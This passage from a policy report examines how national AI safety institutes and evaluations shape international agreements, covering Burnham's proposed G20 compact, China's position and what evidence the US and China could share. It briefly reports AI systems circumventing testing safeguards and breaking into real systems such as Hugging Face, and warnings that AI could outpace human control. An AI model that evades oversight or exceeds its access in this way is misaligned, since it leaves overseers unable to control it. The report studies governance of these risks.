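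An unnamed person familiar with the British discussions described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition would be easier to form, but it would leave a serious gap, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, the two countries least likely to join. Burnham needs both countries' approval for the compact to achieve what he wants.

### China outside the Network

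China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but does not belong to the Network. Its nearest equivalent to a national institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 at the time of the Paris summit. The association brought together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and presented itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is structured more like the French and Indian hubs than like UK AISI. It began mainly as a way for Chinese experts to take part in international discussions, not as an agency with orders to test each new model.

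In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and American frontier models that covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, among other risks. Its researchers defined "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable dangers. They found that no model had crossed a red line, but they couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI were similarly uncertain about these risks in their own models that year, though they used different thresholds.

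American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need a model evaluation to agree on this, because it makes sense however capable AI becomes. A limit on a model's hacking ability would be harder to agree on, since both sides would first have to accept a way to measure it.

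It is hard to find a forum where the United States and China could work this out. The Network includes the United States but not China. The International AI Safety Report lists China but not the United States among those who nominated advisers, although many Americans helped write the report. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among its senior advisers. The UN panel is open to both countries, but the United States objects to it. Neither country signed the Paris Call. Both belong to the G20, so Burnham has good reason to try there despite the poor odds.

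Chinese scholars seem to take the UN panel seriously. Within a week of the panel's first report, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had published an analysis titled *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), with "consensus" and "implementation" in its subtitle. One university centre can't speak for the Chinese government, but Chinese officials could find it easier to cite the UN panel than an institute in London or Washington.

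Tests of models that anyone can download are probably the easiest evidence for both sides to accept. When British and American evaluators published their assessment of Kimi K3, Chinese researchers could run their own tests on the same model rather than trust the published results. But such tests expose Chinese developers more than American ones, because the strongest American models are closed, so Beijing would have good reason to ask for something in return.

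For closed models, a laboratory in a third country could run a test that both governments had approved. Singapore's institute might be a candidate because it has led joint tests. But American developers would have to supply their models, and in 2026 the White House was reluctant to give even Britain early access. It would be unlikely to allow a test whose details went to Beijing.

Accident records may be more promising, because a company has little reason to invent an accident that would damage its reputation. Governments could tell each other what an agent did and which controls failed without handing over the model. They would still have to remove details that could help an attacker, and each side would worry that the other was hiding its worst accidents.

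### Has an evaluation changed a commitment?

Accidents seem to have influenced governments more than test scores have. The 20 countries that called for an international institution in September cited as a reason recent cases of "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining access to real systems. That description fits the summer's accidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The passage Karadeglija quoted does not mention any national body or its evaluations.

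The best evidence of a national body's influence is UK AISI's November letter to Burnham, which he quoted to a parliamentary committee on the day he proposed the compact. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, the institute's staff wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models.

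Burnham kept the uncertainty when he read UK AISI's finding to MPs. But in the statement that 10 Downing Street released, he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without mentioning how unsure his advisers were. Foreign governments are more likely to see that statement than the version he read to MPs. The missing caveat matters more than it would for a test score, because the finding was a judgement about where the technology was heading, not the result of one test.

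The timing also suggests that the letter didn't create the policy. Libnanews reported that at the time of the Paris meeting on 9 November, three weeks before the letter, Burnham already intended to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency. By the end of the month, he had other reasons for concern. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and his government suspected that AI was used in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

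UK AISI may still have influenced Burnham privately. He became prime minister in July and reportedly needed persuading at first that AI deserved its own cabinet minister. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and Burnham said recent conversations with the institute and company leaders had led him to think AI might soon develop with little human involvement. If those conversations changed his mind, UK AISI helped to produce a proposal that other governments now have to answer, although none has yet committed to anything because of it.

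Governments have publicly cited a national body's findings to support an international commitment, but no evaluation is publicly known to have changed such a commitment. At Bletchley, the commitment instead influenced national testing, since governments promised to build up public testing before their new institutes had any results.

UK AISI's proposed standards could produce the first clear example of a national body's tests helping to determine what other countries agree to. This would happen if the standards include a capability level at which developers must stop or add protections, and G20 leaders adopt it. If the standards cover only how to run and report a test, the leaders will still have to choose that level themselves.
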